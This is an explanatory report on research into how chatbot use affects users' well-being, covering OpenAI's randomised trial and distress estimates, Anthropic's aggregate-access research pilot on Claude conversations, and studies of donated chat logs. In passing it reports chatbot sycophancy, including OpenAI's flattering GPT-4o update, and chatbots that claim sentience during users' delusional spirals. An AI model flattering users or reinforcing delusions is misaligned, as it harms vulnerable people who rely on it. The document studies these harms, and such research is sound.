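Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, how much they socialised with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble in the rest of someone's life. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any effect that appeared within days.

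In a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 real conversations, Phang and colleagues found that spoken ones triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as typed ones. But in the trial, where the researchers decided who used voice, they found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional, and text produced more emotional language on several measures. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice in the first place. An outsider with access to all of ChatGPT's logs but no trial could have wrongly concluded that voice makes people emotional.

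The effects on well-being were small. The table gives the main results from the March 2025 version of the paper. A positive number means a higher score than in the comparison group or, in the last column, a higher score among people who spent more time chatting. All figures are adjusted for people's starting scores.

| Outcome and scale | Voice compared with text (randomised) | Personal topics compared with free choice (randomised) | More time per day (not randomised) |
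|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, 1 to 4 | −0.04 for the distant voice, −0.03 for the warm one | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising, 0 to 5 | No significant difference | No significant difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence, 1 to 5 | −0.07 for the distant voice, −0.11 for the warm one | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use, 1 to 5 | −0.03 for the distant voice, −0.04 for the warm one | −0.03 | +0.04 |

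On these figures, voice looked slightly better for users than text did. The advantage faded among people who used it for longer, and heavy users of the distant voice socialised less than heavy users of text. *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, an article in the newsletter Platformer that month, said that voice had helped reduce loneliness and dependence.

The researchers later revised the paper, and the results in the two randomised columns no longer held. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. It still reports consistently worse outcomes among people who chose to use ChatGPT more.

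A weakness in the original analysis may help explain the change. It compared voice and text users who had spent the same amount of time chatting, but voice itself led people to chat for longer. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 6.16 for the warm voice. At six minutes a day, the analysis was therefore comparing typical voice users with unusually keen text users, which is the kind of mismatch randomisation is supposed to prevent. The researchers also tested several conditions against four outcomes, which made it more likely that an apparent effect would arise by chance.

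A finding of no significant effect does not rule out a small effect, or a large effect on a few people. Participants in the voice groups could still type to ChatGPT because OpenAI could not turn off text for them, which would have made any difference between the groups harder to detect. The 1,558 people who did not complete the study may have differed from those who did. The nine groups ended up similar in size, which makes it less likely that one version of ChatGPT led more people to quit than the others did, but many people who found daily chatting unpleasant may still have dropped out.

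### The heaviest users

The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28. The top tenth by time spent, about 98 people, socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot by the end of the month. Across the whole trial, the correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.22. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so time spent could account for roughly 5% of the variation in that change.

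Even that 5% may not be an effect of ChatGPT. Jason Phang, the OpenAI researcher who led the first study, told Platformer that these were "correlations from a preliminary study".

In May 2025 a group of academics published a critique of the trial in a medical journal. They argued that lonely people may simply have used the chatbot more, and that the trial's statistical model could not rule this out because it predicted people's final scores instead of the change in them. They imagined a heavy user whose loneliness score falls from the maximum of 32 to 22. He is still lonelier than most people at the end, so his heavy use could look harmful even though he got better.

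The critics were right about the danger, but their example weakens the finding less than it seems to. The model took account of starting scores, so it compared this man mainly with others who had started out just as lonely. Phang and colleagues also calculated the −0.22 correlation for socialising from changes in people's scores, as the critics recommended, and still found a link with heavy use. Neither method accounts for events during the month, such as a quarrel with a friend, that might both isolate someone and lead them to use ChatGPT more. To account for those, researchers would have to randomise how much people use the chatbot, which the critics also proposed.

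To isolate the effect of personal conversation, the critics preferred a comparison with the group given impersonal topics, because people who could choose their own topics sometimes chose personal ones. But the people who could choose were closer to normal ChatGPT users. No group went without a chatbot altogether, which Phang and colleagues listed among the things they would change if they ran the trial again.

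The lack of a comparison group that used no chatbot also undermines the critics' reading. They wanted readers to focus on the finding that participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks, especially with the warm voice. Without that group, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the time of year, made the difference. The advantage of the warm voice was also among the results that disappeared in the revision.

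The critics also pointed out that the effects were tiny and that five minutes a day was unlikely to make anyone lonely. This is a good reason not to blame ChatGPT for the loneliness of people in the trial, but it offers little reassurance about someone who talks to it for four hours a night, since nobody in the trial came close to that. The critics themselves warned against treating the lack of clear evidence of harm as proof of safety.

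### How many users are in distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of distress among ChatGPT users. It estimated that, of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

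OpenAI reported percentages of messages as well as of users. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental* estimated at 1.8 million messages a week.

These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal.

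The classifiers' mistakes can distort the trend even more than the totals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 users in a million are psychotic or manic, and that a classifier detects 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.05% of everyone else. The table shows what the company would report at the start, after the number of ill users had halved, and after engineers had improved the classifier without any change in the users.

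| Invented case, per million users | Really ill | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 240 | 500 | 0.074% |
| Half as many users are ill | 150 | 120 | 500 | 0.062% |
| Same users, fewer false alarms | 300 | 240 | 200 | 0.044% |

At first, the company would report about two and a half times the true number. If the number of ill users then halved, the reported share would fall by only 16%. If the engineers instead cut the false-positive rate to 0.02%, the reported share would fall by about 40%, even though nobody had got better.

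Anyone who knew the error rates could correct for them:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

With the starting numbers, this gives (0.074% − 0.05%) ÷ (80% − 0.05%), or 0.03%, which matches the example's original 300 people in a million. But a small error in the false-positive rate changes the result a lot. If the company believed the rate was 0.06%, the estimate would drop to about 175 people in a million. If it believed the rate was 0.08%, the estimate would be negative.

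A more practical check is to have clinicians read a random sample of the flagged conversations. In the example, they would find that only about a third came from people who were ill. This check would not show how many ill users the classifier had missed, such as someone in a manic episode who asks only for help with a business plan. The clinicians would also have to read some very private conversations, though OpenAI staff already read some chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes these staff as a tiny group that cannot keep up.

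OpenAI published its estimates without the results of such a check, which would have let readers judge how many false alarms the estimates included.

### Whether things are getting better

About two weeks before OpenAI released the estimates, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which excerpts the New York Times investigation, the estimates came from a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release in August. Because they cover only one period, they can't show whether the problem has got smaller.

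Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, made this point in the New York Times the day after the estimates came out. He argued that people deserved more than the company's word, and he wanted OpenAI to release figures for earlier months and then report regularly, perhaps every quarter, as other technology companies do on harmful content. Platformer praised OpenAI for publishing the estimates and hoped for an update within six months to a year.

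OpenAI's evidence of improvement concerned the model's replies. The company estimated that its October update had reduced the rate of undesirable replies in real conversations by 65% for psychosis and mania, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It gave no starting rates, so readers can't tell how common undesirable replies remained. A 65% reduction could be from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

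OpenAI's test scores can't supply the missing information. The share of GPT-5's replies that OpenAI's automated graders judged acceptable in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions rose from 27% to 92%. But OpenAI built the tests around cases its models had handled badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that the error rates do not represent normal use.

Outsiders can also run tests of this kind. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the MIT lab that had worked on the trial found that the new model handled simulated mental health crises much better but still struggled when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

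OpenAI warned that future estimates might not be comparable with those from October, because it would keep changing its definitions and methods. That is reasonable, since the company shouldn't keep using a bad classifier just to make its estimates comparable. But whenever it switched, it could run the old and new classifiers on the same sample, as statistical agencies do when they change how they measure unemployment. Readers could then tell how much of a change in the estimates was due to the new method.

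In February 2026 OpenAI published *An update on our mental health-related work*. The update gave no new estimates, but if the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania had stayed at 0.07%, that would be about 630,000 of the more than 900 million people then using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI described tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and a planned feature that would let adult users name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user seemed to need support. It also reported that a California court had combined a number of mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT into a single proceeding and that lawyers planned to file more. Those cases may eventually produce the figures for earlier months that Adler asked for.

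### The studies that stay inside

When a company decides which of its studies to publish, readers can be misled even if every published number is correct. Suppose a company runs 20 studies of a feature that has no effect on loneliness. By the usual statistical standard, about one will show an effect by chance. If that study suggests a benefit and the company publishes no others, the public will see a false result, honestly reported. A company can also delay publishing a bad result until it has replaced the product.

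The March 2025 studies are evidence against the most cynical view of OpenAI. The company published an unflattering finding about its heaviest users that outsiders could not have discovered at the time. Platformer contrasted this favourably with Meta's behaviour after Frances Haugen's disclosures. The researchers had publicly registered the trial's main questions beforehand, so outsiders would have noticed if the answers were not published. But those questions concerned voice and conversation topics. The finding about heavy users came from further analysis, and OpenAI could have omitted it without breaking any public commitment.

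OpenAI published the finding but did not act on it quickly. The safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage people to take a break during very long sessions. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of their colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. The company did not take up the suggestion for months, until reports emerged of users who had come to serious harm. It introduced break reminders in August 2025.

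The colleagues had a point about the evidence, but OpenAI was better placed than anyone to improve it. It could have shown the reminders to a random half of the heavy users who agreed to take part, and surveyed everyone a month later. If the reminders reduced people's time on ChatGPT and those people also became less lonely, that would have been much stronger evidence that heavy use was harmful. OpenAI may have run some version of this experiment when it introduced the reminders, since technology companies routinely test new features on some of their users first, but outsiders have no way to find out.

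Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and agree to take part. Facebook's experience with its news-feed experiment shows why. But a company can follow this principle and still change how a chatbot treats people emotionally without asking them, as long as it doesn't study the emotional effects. Under this principle, OpenAI would have needed users' consent if its April 2025 test of its flattering GPT-4o update had also measured whether they became lonelier.

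A dispute over OpenAI's economic research suggests how pressure on publication might work. Wired reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left the company that September and had told colleagues in a parting message that the economics team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. Unnamed sources told Wired that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses.

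Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was putting AI into the world, it should help solve the problems as well as publish research about them. A spokesman said the team did rigorous work and that its scope had grown since the company hired its first chief economist. Cunningham's complaint was about economics, so it is not evidence that OpenAI has suppressed a study of loneliness. Kwon's position is defensible for a company, but it could delay the publication of findings about a harm until the company has a solution.

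OpenAI also pays for some outside research, including grants for work on teenagers, but this does not reveal what its own staff have found. American law requires the sponsors of many drug trials to list them in a public register soon after they begin and to report the results later, so outsiders can tell when results are missing. AI companies could partly remedy the problem by registering their studies of users' well-being in a similar way, keeping commercially sensitive details private until a product is released. Product experiments would be the hardest cases, because companies run so many and most have nothing to do with mental health. A rule would work better if it covered both experiments that measure well-being and any large test of a change to the chatbot's personality, whatever the company chose to measure. Covering only the first kind would give companies another reason not to measure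 well-being.

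## Anthropic's trial of outside research on Claude conversations

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (26 August 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups wrote their own questions about people's conversations with Claude. This gave outsiders some say in what was studied, whereas a public register would only tell them which studies a company had begun. Anthropic ran the analysis and gave the groups totals and categories, a form of aggregate access. The company believes that no outsiders had previously run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. OpenAI's work with MIT came close, but OpenAI's own team analysed the logs.

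### From a question to a category

The pilot relied on Anthropic Insights, a system the company first called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Clio* as a way to find patterns in millions of conversations without anyone having to read them.

The Stanford group had Claude rate how much was at stake in the tasks people brought to it. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions the group wrote. For each conversation, Claude had to consider how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage a mistake would do. It then picked one of four levels (ephemeral, operational, consequential or high stakes) or answered that the conversation involved no task with clear stakes. Personal notes count as ephemeral, a client email that needs careful wording as consequential, and a contract with legal liability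 as high stakes.

Suppose a user named Maria gives Claude her name and address and asks for help answering an eviction notice before a court deadline. On a multiple-choice question about the stakes of the conversation, Claude would probably choose "high stakes". The system only counts the answers to such questions, so Maria's conversation would add one to the total for that answer.

The researchers also asked an open-ended question, which was what the high-stakes task was. Answers to such questions go through more steps:

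1. A screening question picks out the relevant conversations. In Stanford's sample, 19,447 passed.
2. Claude answers the question in a sentence, under instructions to leave out private information. Maria's answer might be "respond to an eviction notice before a court deadline".
3. Software converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups sentences with similar numbers. Maria's would probably join other housing disputes.
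4. The system discards or merges groups with too few conversations or too few different accounts. Someone who discussed the same eviction fifty times could not form a group alone.
5. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details. A model then checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.
6. The system sorts the groups into broader ones. Stanford's high-stakes tasks ended up in 61 groups under 11 headings.

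Each group comes with a breakdown of its answers to the other questions. The Stanford researchers used these breakdowns to find that about 24% of conversations seeking legal and financial guidance were high stakes, without seeing any of the conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues could not offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, because the existing methods don't suit descriptions written in ordinary language, so they tested the system instead. When they ran it on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. They also generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and the system identified the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Topics are fairly easy to recognise, however, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns readers not to cite such figures for questions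 about users' emotions or Claude's behaviour, which the 2024 tests did not cover.

### The terms of the pilot

In February 2026, Anthropic began partnerships with the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It chose them because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with a rough first attempt. Each group received results from its own sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

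| Group | Conversations | Subject | Open-ended categories altered or removed | Full write-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot | How people work with Claude | 1.9%, covering 4.28% of conversations | Published |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | How people feel while using it | 3.33%, covering 3.85% of conversations, plus one entire question | Unfinished in early December 2026 |
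| METR | Claude Code, a programming agent | How much time it saves | 1.8%, covering 2.96% of conversations | Unfinished in early December 2026 |

All the conversations came from people on free or individual paid plans, because Anthropic excluded its business customers. It also excluded Claude Code users who had not agreed to let the company train models on their data. People who agree may use Claude Code differently from people who refuse.

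The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. They also explicitly allow the partners to publish findings that are inconvenient for the company. Accuracy is the easiest of the four grounds to stretch, since a company that dislikes an interpretation can usually find something inaccurate in it. In this pilot, Anthropic asked for corrections only to descriptions of its research methods and how its system worked.

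By Michael Wagner's criteria, the partners had real control over their questions and conclusions, but very little over the data. Anthropic's staff helped turn each question into a form the system could handle, its lawyers and privacy team approved the final version, and its Societal Impacts team made the final decision on which results to hand over. Anthropic also paid for the analysis and does not have to repeat it, so a group that hopes to be invited back has some reason to avoid conflict with the company, even with a contract that protects the group's right to publish.

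### What the groups found

The Stanford paper's best-known result is that 56% of the conversations in which Claude found a task to assess involved consequential or high-stakes work. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly give AI tasks for which nobody will hold them to account. Claude found no task in 34% of conversations, so the share of the whole sample is about 37%. Anthropic dropped this qualification in its announcement, writing that "over half of Claude conversations" involved consequential tasks. The result is also less dramatic than it sounds because the consequential level is broad enough to include a delicate email to a client.

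Shao and colleagues found that Claude taught the user something in 67% of the conversations they assessed, but they had first excluded conversations in which the user was not trying to learn. Claude taught the user something in about 47% of the full sample.

In 72% of conversations, the user led and Claude assisted. In about half, a problem such as a vague request or a wrong answer slowed the user down, and in most of those the user tried to fix it. Users reworked Claude's output in 60% of consequential conversations and 52% of high-stakes ones, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%.

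The researchers interpret this last change in two ways. When they present the result, they describe people scrutinising the output most closely before relying on it. In their conclusion, they worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. Both interpretations are plausible. Maria might ask Claude to explain a legal term because she is checking the letter it wrote, or because she has given up on judging it and wants to know what she is about to sign. Reading a few dozen of these conversations might show which was more common, but the researchers could not read them.

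Oxford's findings are preliminary. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. They became more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. The researchers also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related in much the same way as in a separate study of ordinary web browsing.

None of this shows that Claude's warmth makes people happier, since cheerful users may draw warmer replies. Claude also judged both the user's mood and its own behaviour from the same text. If a friendly opening leads it to rate everyone in the conversation as friendly, the two ratings will rise together even when the user's mood and Claude's manner are unrelated. The researchers could reduce this problem by having one model rate only the user's messages and another rate only Claude's.

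METR's results are preliminary too. It asked Claude to estimate how long each programming task would have taken without AI, and compared this with the time the user took. Newer models appeared to save more time than older ones. To test the estimates, METR compared them with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation.

Correlation is a fairly weak test, because guesses that were always double the true time would still correlate perfectly with it. A constant error would matter less for METR's main aim, which was to compare one model with the next. But people may give a newer model different work. If they start giving it long, routine jobs that they used to do themselves, the estimated time savings could grow even if the model were no faster at the old jobs.

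METR had already tried this method on conversations it could read. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff, and estimated that they worked between about 1.5 and 13 times as fast on those tasks. The sample was very small and unusual, but if an estimate looked absurd, METR's researcher could read the transcript or ask the person who had done the work. The pilot gave METR a far larger sample but no way to make those checks. As of 16 November 2026, METR had posted nothing about the pilot in *Notes*, where it publishes rough research updates.

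### Errors nobody can look up

Claude's answers depend heavily on how a researcher words the question, so Anthropic's own staff rewrite their questions over several weeks, looking at the results each time. Outside partners couldn't do this, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review before it left the company. Instead, they practised on WildChat, the public collection of chats, where they could compare Claude's answers with the chats themselves.

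The Stanford researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each question. Claude agreed with them 56% of the time at first. They rewrote the questions until it agreed every time, but they tested the rewrites on the same ten conversations, so the result doesn't show how accurate Claude would be on others. Even ten new conversations would have been weak evidence, because a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time would get all ten right about once in 18 attempts.

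WildChat also contains more casual and creative chat than Claude's traffic does. Some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Anthropic applied them to real Claude conversations, and by then the partners could no longer revise the questions.

Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had made the descriptions misleading. It left that question out of its figures for altered and removed categories, which kept the Oxford total below 5%. Anthropic may well have been right, but its research rules prevented even its own staff from reading the conversations to check.

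The appendix explains how such errors arise. If a question asks what Claude did wrong and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every conversation. The instructions for writing descriptions also favour clear statements of harm, so that the system doesn't miss real dangers. As a result, ordinary legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore advises researchers to measure how common a harm is by counting answers to multiple-choice questions, rather than by the size of these groups.

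This advice is sound, but it also gives Anthropic a ready answer to any alarming category. If a group in the results were titled "encouraging users to rely on Claude instead of friends", Anthropic could say that the system exaggerates and a critic could say that it had found something serious, but neither could show anyone a conversation to settle the matter.

The altered and removed categories raise a similar difficulty, because the missing material was not a random sample. Anthropic says it shared most of what the system found about misuse and held back only descriptions of how people had got around its safeguards. Shao and colleagues give a somewhat different account, saying that the company removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies before sharing the data.

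Omissions of this size are most serious for research on rare harms and hardly matter for common behaviour. If 4.28% of conversations are missing and half of the rest involve some behaviour, its true share must be between about 48% and 52%. But if only 1% of the remaining conversations involve it, the true share could be anywhere from just under 1% to more than 5%.

Rare behaviour is hard to measure this way even when nothing is missing. In October 2026 Anthropic used the same system on 250,000 conversations to answer a question of its own about the American midterm elections. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests violating Anthropic's election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations. In a sample of 250,000, that would be five conversations, so a handful of mistakes by Claude could double the figure or reduce it to zero.

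Researchers can check Claude's judgement without reading the conversations by comparing it with what the computer recorded automatically. In Anthropic's own study of Claude Code, the software's records showed that some code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions that the company's classifier had labelled as writing or changing code. Outside partners could ask for similar checks. These would work well for programming but not for questions such as whether a user felt lonely, which no automatic record shows.

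### The privacy audit

Before releasing the results, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to attack them. The company first listed what an attacker should not be able to do: link a named person to something they discussed with Claude, learn a sensitive fact about that person or about a small group, such as one local congregation, or discover an organisation's secret plans.

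In its threat model, Anthropic assumed a competent outsider with the published results, any publicly available information, and the most capable AI models available. After the audit, it revised the threat model to add that an attack can succeed without identifying one individual. Narrowing the possibilities to twenty people might be harmless if the subject is swimming, but not if it is how to leave a partner.

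The Imperial team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credit, with more available. They could not identify any users, but they linked one category to a popular open-source software project because the category's description repeated distinctive phrases from the project. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to make descriptions less likely to copy such phrases.

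This is good evidence that the published results are safe, and much better evidence than the company's word. Categories describe what many people have in common, so they are much harder to trace to individuals than the interviews Anthropic published in December 2025, each of which contains dozens of clues about one person. The audit did not cover the conversations themselves, which Anthropic still holds and which a hacker or a dishonest employee might reach.

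Anthropic's main response to the audit will be to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a category. That will protect people better but make unusual experiences harder to study. A problem that arose in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 25 times in a sample of this size, and a stricter minimum might remove it or merge it into a more ordinary category. Larger samples would help because they would include more people with the same problem.

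### After the conversation ends

If Maria thanks Claude and closes the app, the system may classify her conversation as productive, but it has no record of whether she sent the letter, missed the deadline or kept her home. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio analyses conversations and cannot observe what people do as a result of them. The Stanford findings on learning have the same gap, because a conversation in which Claude explains fractions well doesn't show whether the user remembers them a few days later.

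The researchers could not follow a person from one month to the next because each study in the pilot drew its own random sample of conversations. They also had no comparison group and no questionnaires about loneliness or mood, so they could not tell whether Claude had caused any distress that appeared in the conversations.

Percentages of conversations are easy to mistake for percentages of people. Any conversation in the sample is a hundred times as likely to come from someone who starts a hundred conversations in two weeks as from someone who starts one. In an earlier study, Anthropic classified 2.9% of Claude.ai conversations as emotional, including requests for relationship advice. That could mean that many users sometimes have such conversations or that a small group has them constantly, a difference that is crucial for research on dependence.

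Anthropic could overcome some of these limits without releasing transcripts. It could invite users to complete a survey several times over six months, analyse their conversations on its own computers, and give researchers only the combined results for large groups. With users' consent, it could assign some of them at random to a version of Claude that encouraged them to talk to friends. Anthropic says it would revisit its privacy rules if it supported research that followed people over time, because collecting information about the same people repeatedly makes them easier to identify.

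Even a study like that would reveal little about children. Anthropic's terms require Claude.ai users to be at least 18. Some teenagers lie about their age, so their conversations may be in the sample, but the results don't separate them from those of adults. A researcher could ask Claude to guess which users were minors, but it would mostly find those who mentioned school or their parents and miss those who were careful to sound older.

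Researchers also can't assume that children react as adults do. A thirteen-year-old who asks Claude how to handle a quarrel may still be learning how friends make up, and usually has less experience than an adult to compare the advice with. A finding that most adults stay in charge of their work with Claude is therefore no reason to expect the same of a child doing homework. Teenagers who evade an age limit may also differ from those who use a chatbot designed for their age group.

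### Whether researchers need the conversations themselves

Anthropic argues that outsiders previously had to rely on companies' reports, which often cover questions the companies chose, or on public collections of chats, which may not reflect how most people use AI. Aggregate access lets outsiders ask their own questions about real usage while keeping the conversations private and the logs away from competitors. In 2024, Nicholas urged AI companies to try larger programmes for sharing data with researchers, and Anthropic has now tried one.

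The choice of research question can greatly affect which uses of AI a study covers. The AI Observatory, a project by researchers at Stanford, MIT and elsewhere, gathered 24,521 conversations that users had agreed to share. According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), the filters that Anthropic uses for its Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and work, would exclude 48% of them. The excluded conversations were disproportionately about subjects such as health, relationships and sex. Excluding them makes sense in a study of the economy, but a reader who treated the Index as a description of how people use AI in general would miss much of what matters for users' well-being.

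Before Anthropic announced the pilot, Anka Reuel, who co-leads the Observatory, said of what companies reported about their users, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." She was quoted in Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, an article for MIT Technology Review. The pilot only partly meets her objection. Stanford asked different questions from Anthropic's but used the same system to answer them, so a flaw in that system could mislead both.

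*Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, which sells privacy-compliance services, called the partners' independence meaningful but bounded because Anthropic controlled the data and the means of analysing it. The Center for Humane Technology's proposal to let researchers follow anonymised users across many sessions would go much further than the pilot. With the transcripts, researchers could check a classification and see how a relationship with a chatbot developed. But someone might recognise a user from a long series of transcripts, and the people most worth studying would often be the most harmed by being identified.

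When Anthropic uses the system to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum group sizes and can trace results to individual accounts. A few authorised employees may then read flagged conversations. Keeping researchers away from the text is therefore a choice about what users should have to accept. That choice is reasonable, because people who expect a company to investigate fraud may not expect a psychologist to read about their divorce.

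As a compromise, Anthropic could let a few outside reviewers read a random sample on its premises, under strict confidentiality, solely to check the classifications. With 400 conversations, they could estimate the error rate for a multiple-choice question to within about five percentage points. Anthropic could ask users for permission first. The users who agreed might have less sensitive conversations than the rest, so the check would be imperfect, but readers would still learn far more from it than from ten WildChat chats. For rare categories, the reviewers would need to read extra conversations that Claude had placed in those categories.

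Anthropic has not said how many more studies it will support, but it has invited interested researchers to fill in a form. It found the pilot slow and labour-intensive. Computing costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations in 2024 at $48.81. Most of the work was helping outsiders write their questions and having staff examine every category before release. Having reviewers read conversations would add to that work.

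## Research on conversations that users donate

Researchers can avoid many of the difficulties in Anthropic's pilot by asking users to share their conversations. A company holds all the logs, but users can usually access their own, and those who agree to share them can also answer questions about their lives. The researchers can then read the chats, and they don't need the company's approval to publish their findings. However, they lose control over who ends up in the sample.

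### Ways of getting the conversations

ChatGPT users can request a file of their past conversations in the settings and pass it on to a researcher. People in the European Union have a legal right to such a file under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, researchers built a website that guided participants through requesting the file. Of the 300 participants, 149 lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally doesn't apply, and could take part because OpenAI offers the download there too. Some states, such as California, have similar laws, but in states without them OpenAI could withdraw the download.

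If a company has no export tool, researchers can write one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, used a browser extension that saved people's Character.AI conversations as a file. The extension ran on the user's computer, and users could remove sensitive passages before uploading anything. Nicholas notes that such tools can stop working when a company redesigns its website, and that conversations in phone apps are harder to collect because researchers may have to record the screen.

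Researchers can also collect conversations by offering a free chatbot. *WildChat* (2024) describes a collection of a million conversations from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, which usually cost money at the time. A later version has about 4.7 million conversations. Anthropic's partners tested their questions on this collection.

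Other researchers buy access through an intermediary. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 Americans whom the data company Measure Protocol had paid to take part. They searched about 84,000 conversations on money and health for signs of confusion, such as a user asking the same thing again. When answers were short, a more varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated questions, but this association weakened as answers got longer. Through the intermediary, the researchers got conversations with two companies' products without recruiting thousands of people themselves, though only about 3,000 of the conversations were with Gemini.

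### What researchers have found in them

Zhang and colleagues used Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, to recruit 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. Everyone received $4 for completing a survey, and 237 people also gave their chat histories for another $20. The histories contained 464,687 messages.

Only 11.8% of the respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few words. Of the people who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that an AI model classified as companionship. Role-play explains some of the difference, since a user who writes a love scene with a fictional prince may not be looking for a partner. The researchers might have concluded that only a minority of users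 came for companionship if they had seen just the survey question, or that almost everyone did if they had seen just the chats.

People who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, whichever of these three measures the researchers used. The link was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot, but only when the researchers measured companionship use by people's stated main reason for using chatbots. Heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being in the survey, but not in the analysis of donated chats. The researchers questioned everyone only once, so they could not tell whether companionship with a chatbot had made people unhappy or unhappy people had sought it out.

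*Bowling with ChatGPT* could follow the same people for years because their donated files went back as far as December 2022. Each of the 300 participants had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and their files contained about 138,000 conversations. The share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Companionship was still a small part of their use, rising from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average participant's exchanges. The share of conversations in which participants took up a suggestion from ChatGPT about how to continue rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

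These trends may not apply to everyone who has tried ChatGPT, because the researchers recruited current users and so missed people who experimented with it in 2023 and gave up. GPT-4o labelled the conversations, and it agreed with human judges on the user's relationship with ChatGPT only 72% of the time. It read ChatGPT's replies as well as the users' messages, and those replies became more human in style over time, so it may have labelled some later exchanges as more companionable even though the users had not changed.

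*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users. The researchers sought out users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and collected the logs from them or their families. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. One of the 19 had died by suicide. The researchers used Google's Gemini to check the messages for 28 features, such as delusional thinking by the user or a claim by the chatbot to be sentient.

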